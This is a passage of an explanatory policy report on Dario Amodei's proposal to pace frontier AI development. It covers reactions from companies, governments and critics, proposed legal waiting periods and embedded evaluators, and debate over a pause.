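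Leaders of other companies quickly agreed in general terms, but neither Sam Altman nor Elon Musk endorsed the whole plan. Altman said OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Musk added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down*.

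The US and Chinese governments were less welcoming. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. The Chinese reaction is understandable, since Amodei asks China to cooperate on safety while asking Washington to deny it chips.

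Some critics object to who is making the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doesn't think the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. The leading company does gain if everyone slows down. That is a reason for a government to set the pace instead, but it doesn't make the danger less real.

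On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for a law. Companies would have to admit embedded evaluators and assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally and when they release it. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block training or release. They could also stop models above certain capability levels, which Amodei doesn't specify, unless safety had improved to match.

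The law would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security. Amodei calls these measures experiments, so Anthropic could drop them.

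A legal waiting period could shrink America's lead far more than the rules Alexander considered. If a company built two much more capable models a year and made no progress during the waits, it would lose four to six months a year, most of America's current lead of six or seven months. The actual loss would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model and Chinese laboratories would have less to copy. Two 14-day waits would lose at most four weeks.

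Others think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get there first. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks America's lead is large enough to make that objection manageable. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. Asking this of anyone who cites China as the reason for not stopping would show whether China is really the obstacle.

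Evaluators have begun work inside Anthropic, but Mowshowitz reports that the laboratories haven't given them everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. The voluntary accord that technology companies signed at the White House in September recommends similar oversight across the industry. Amodei can point to the planned channel between the two governments for reporting AI incidents, which doesn't require either country to slow down.
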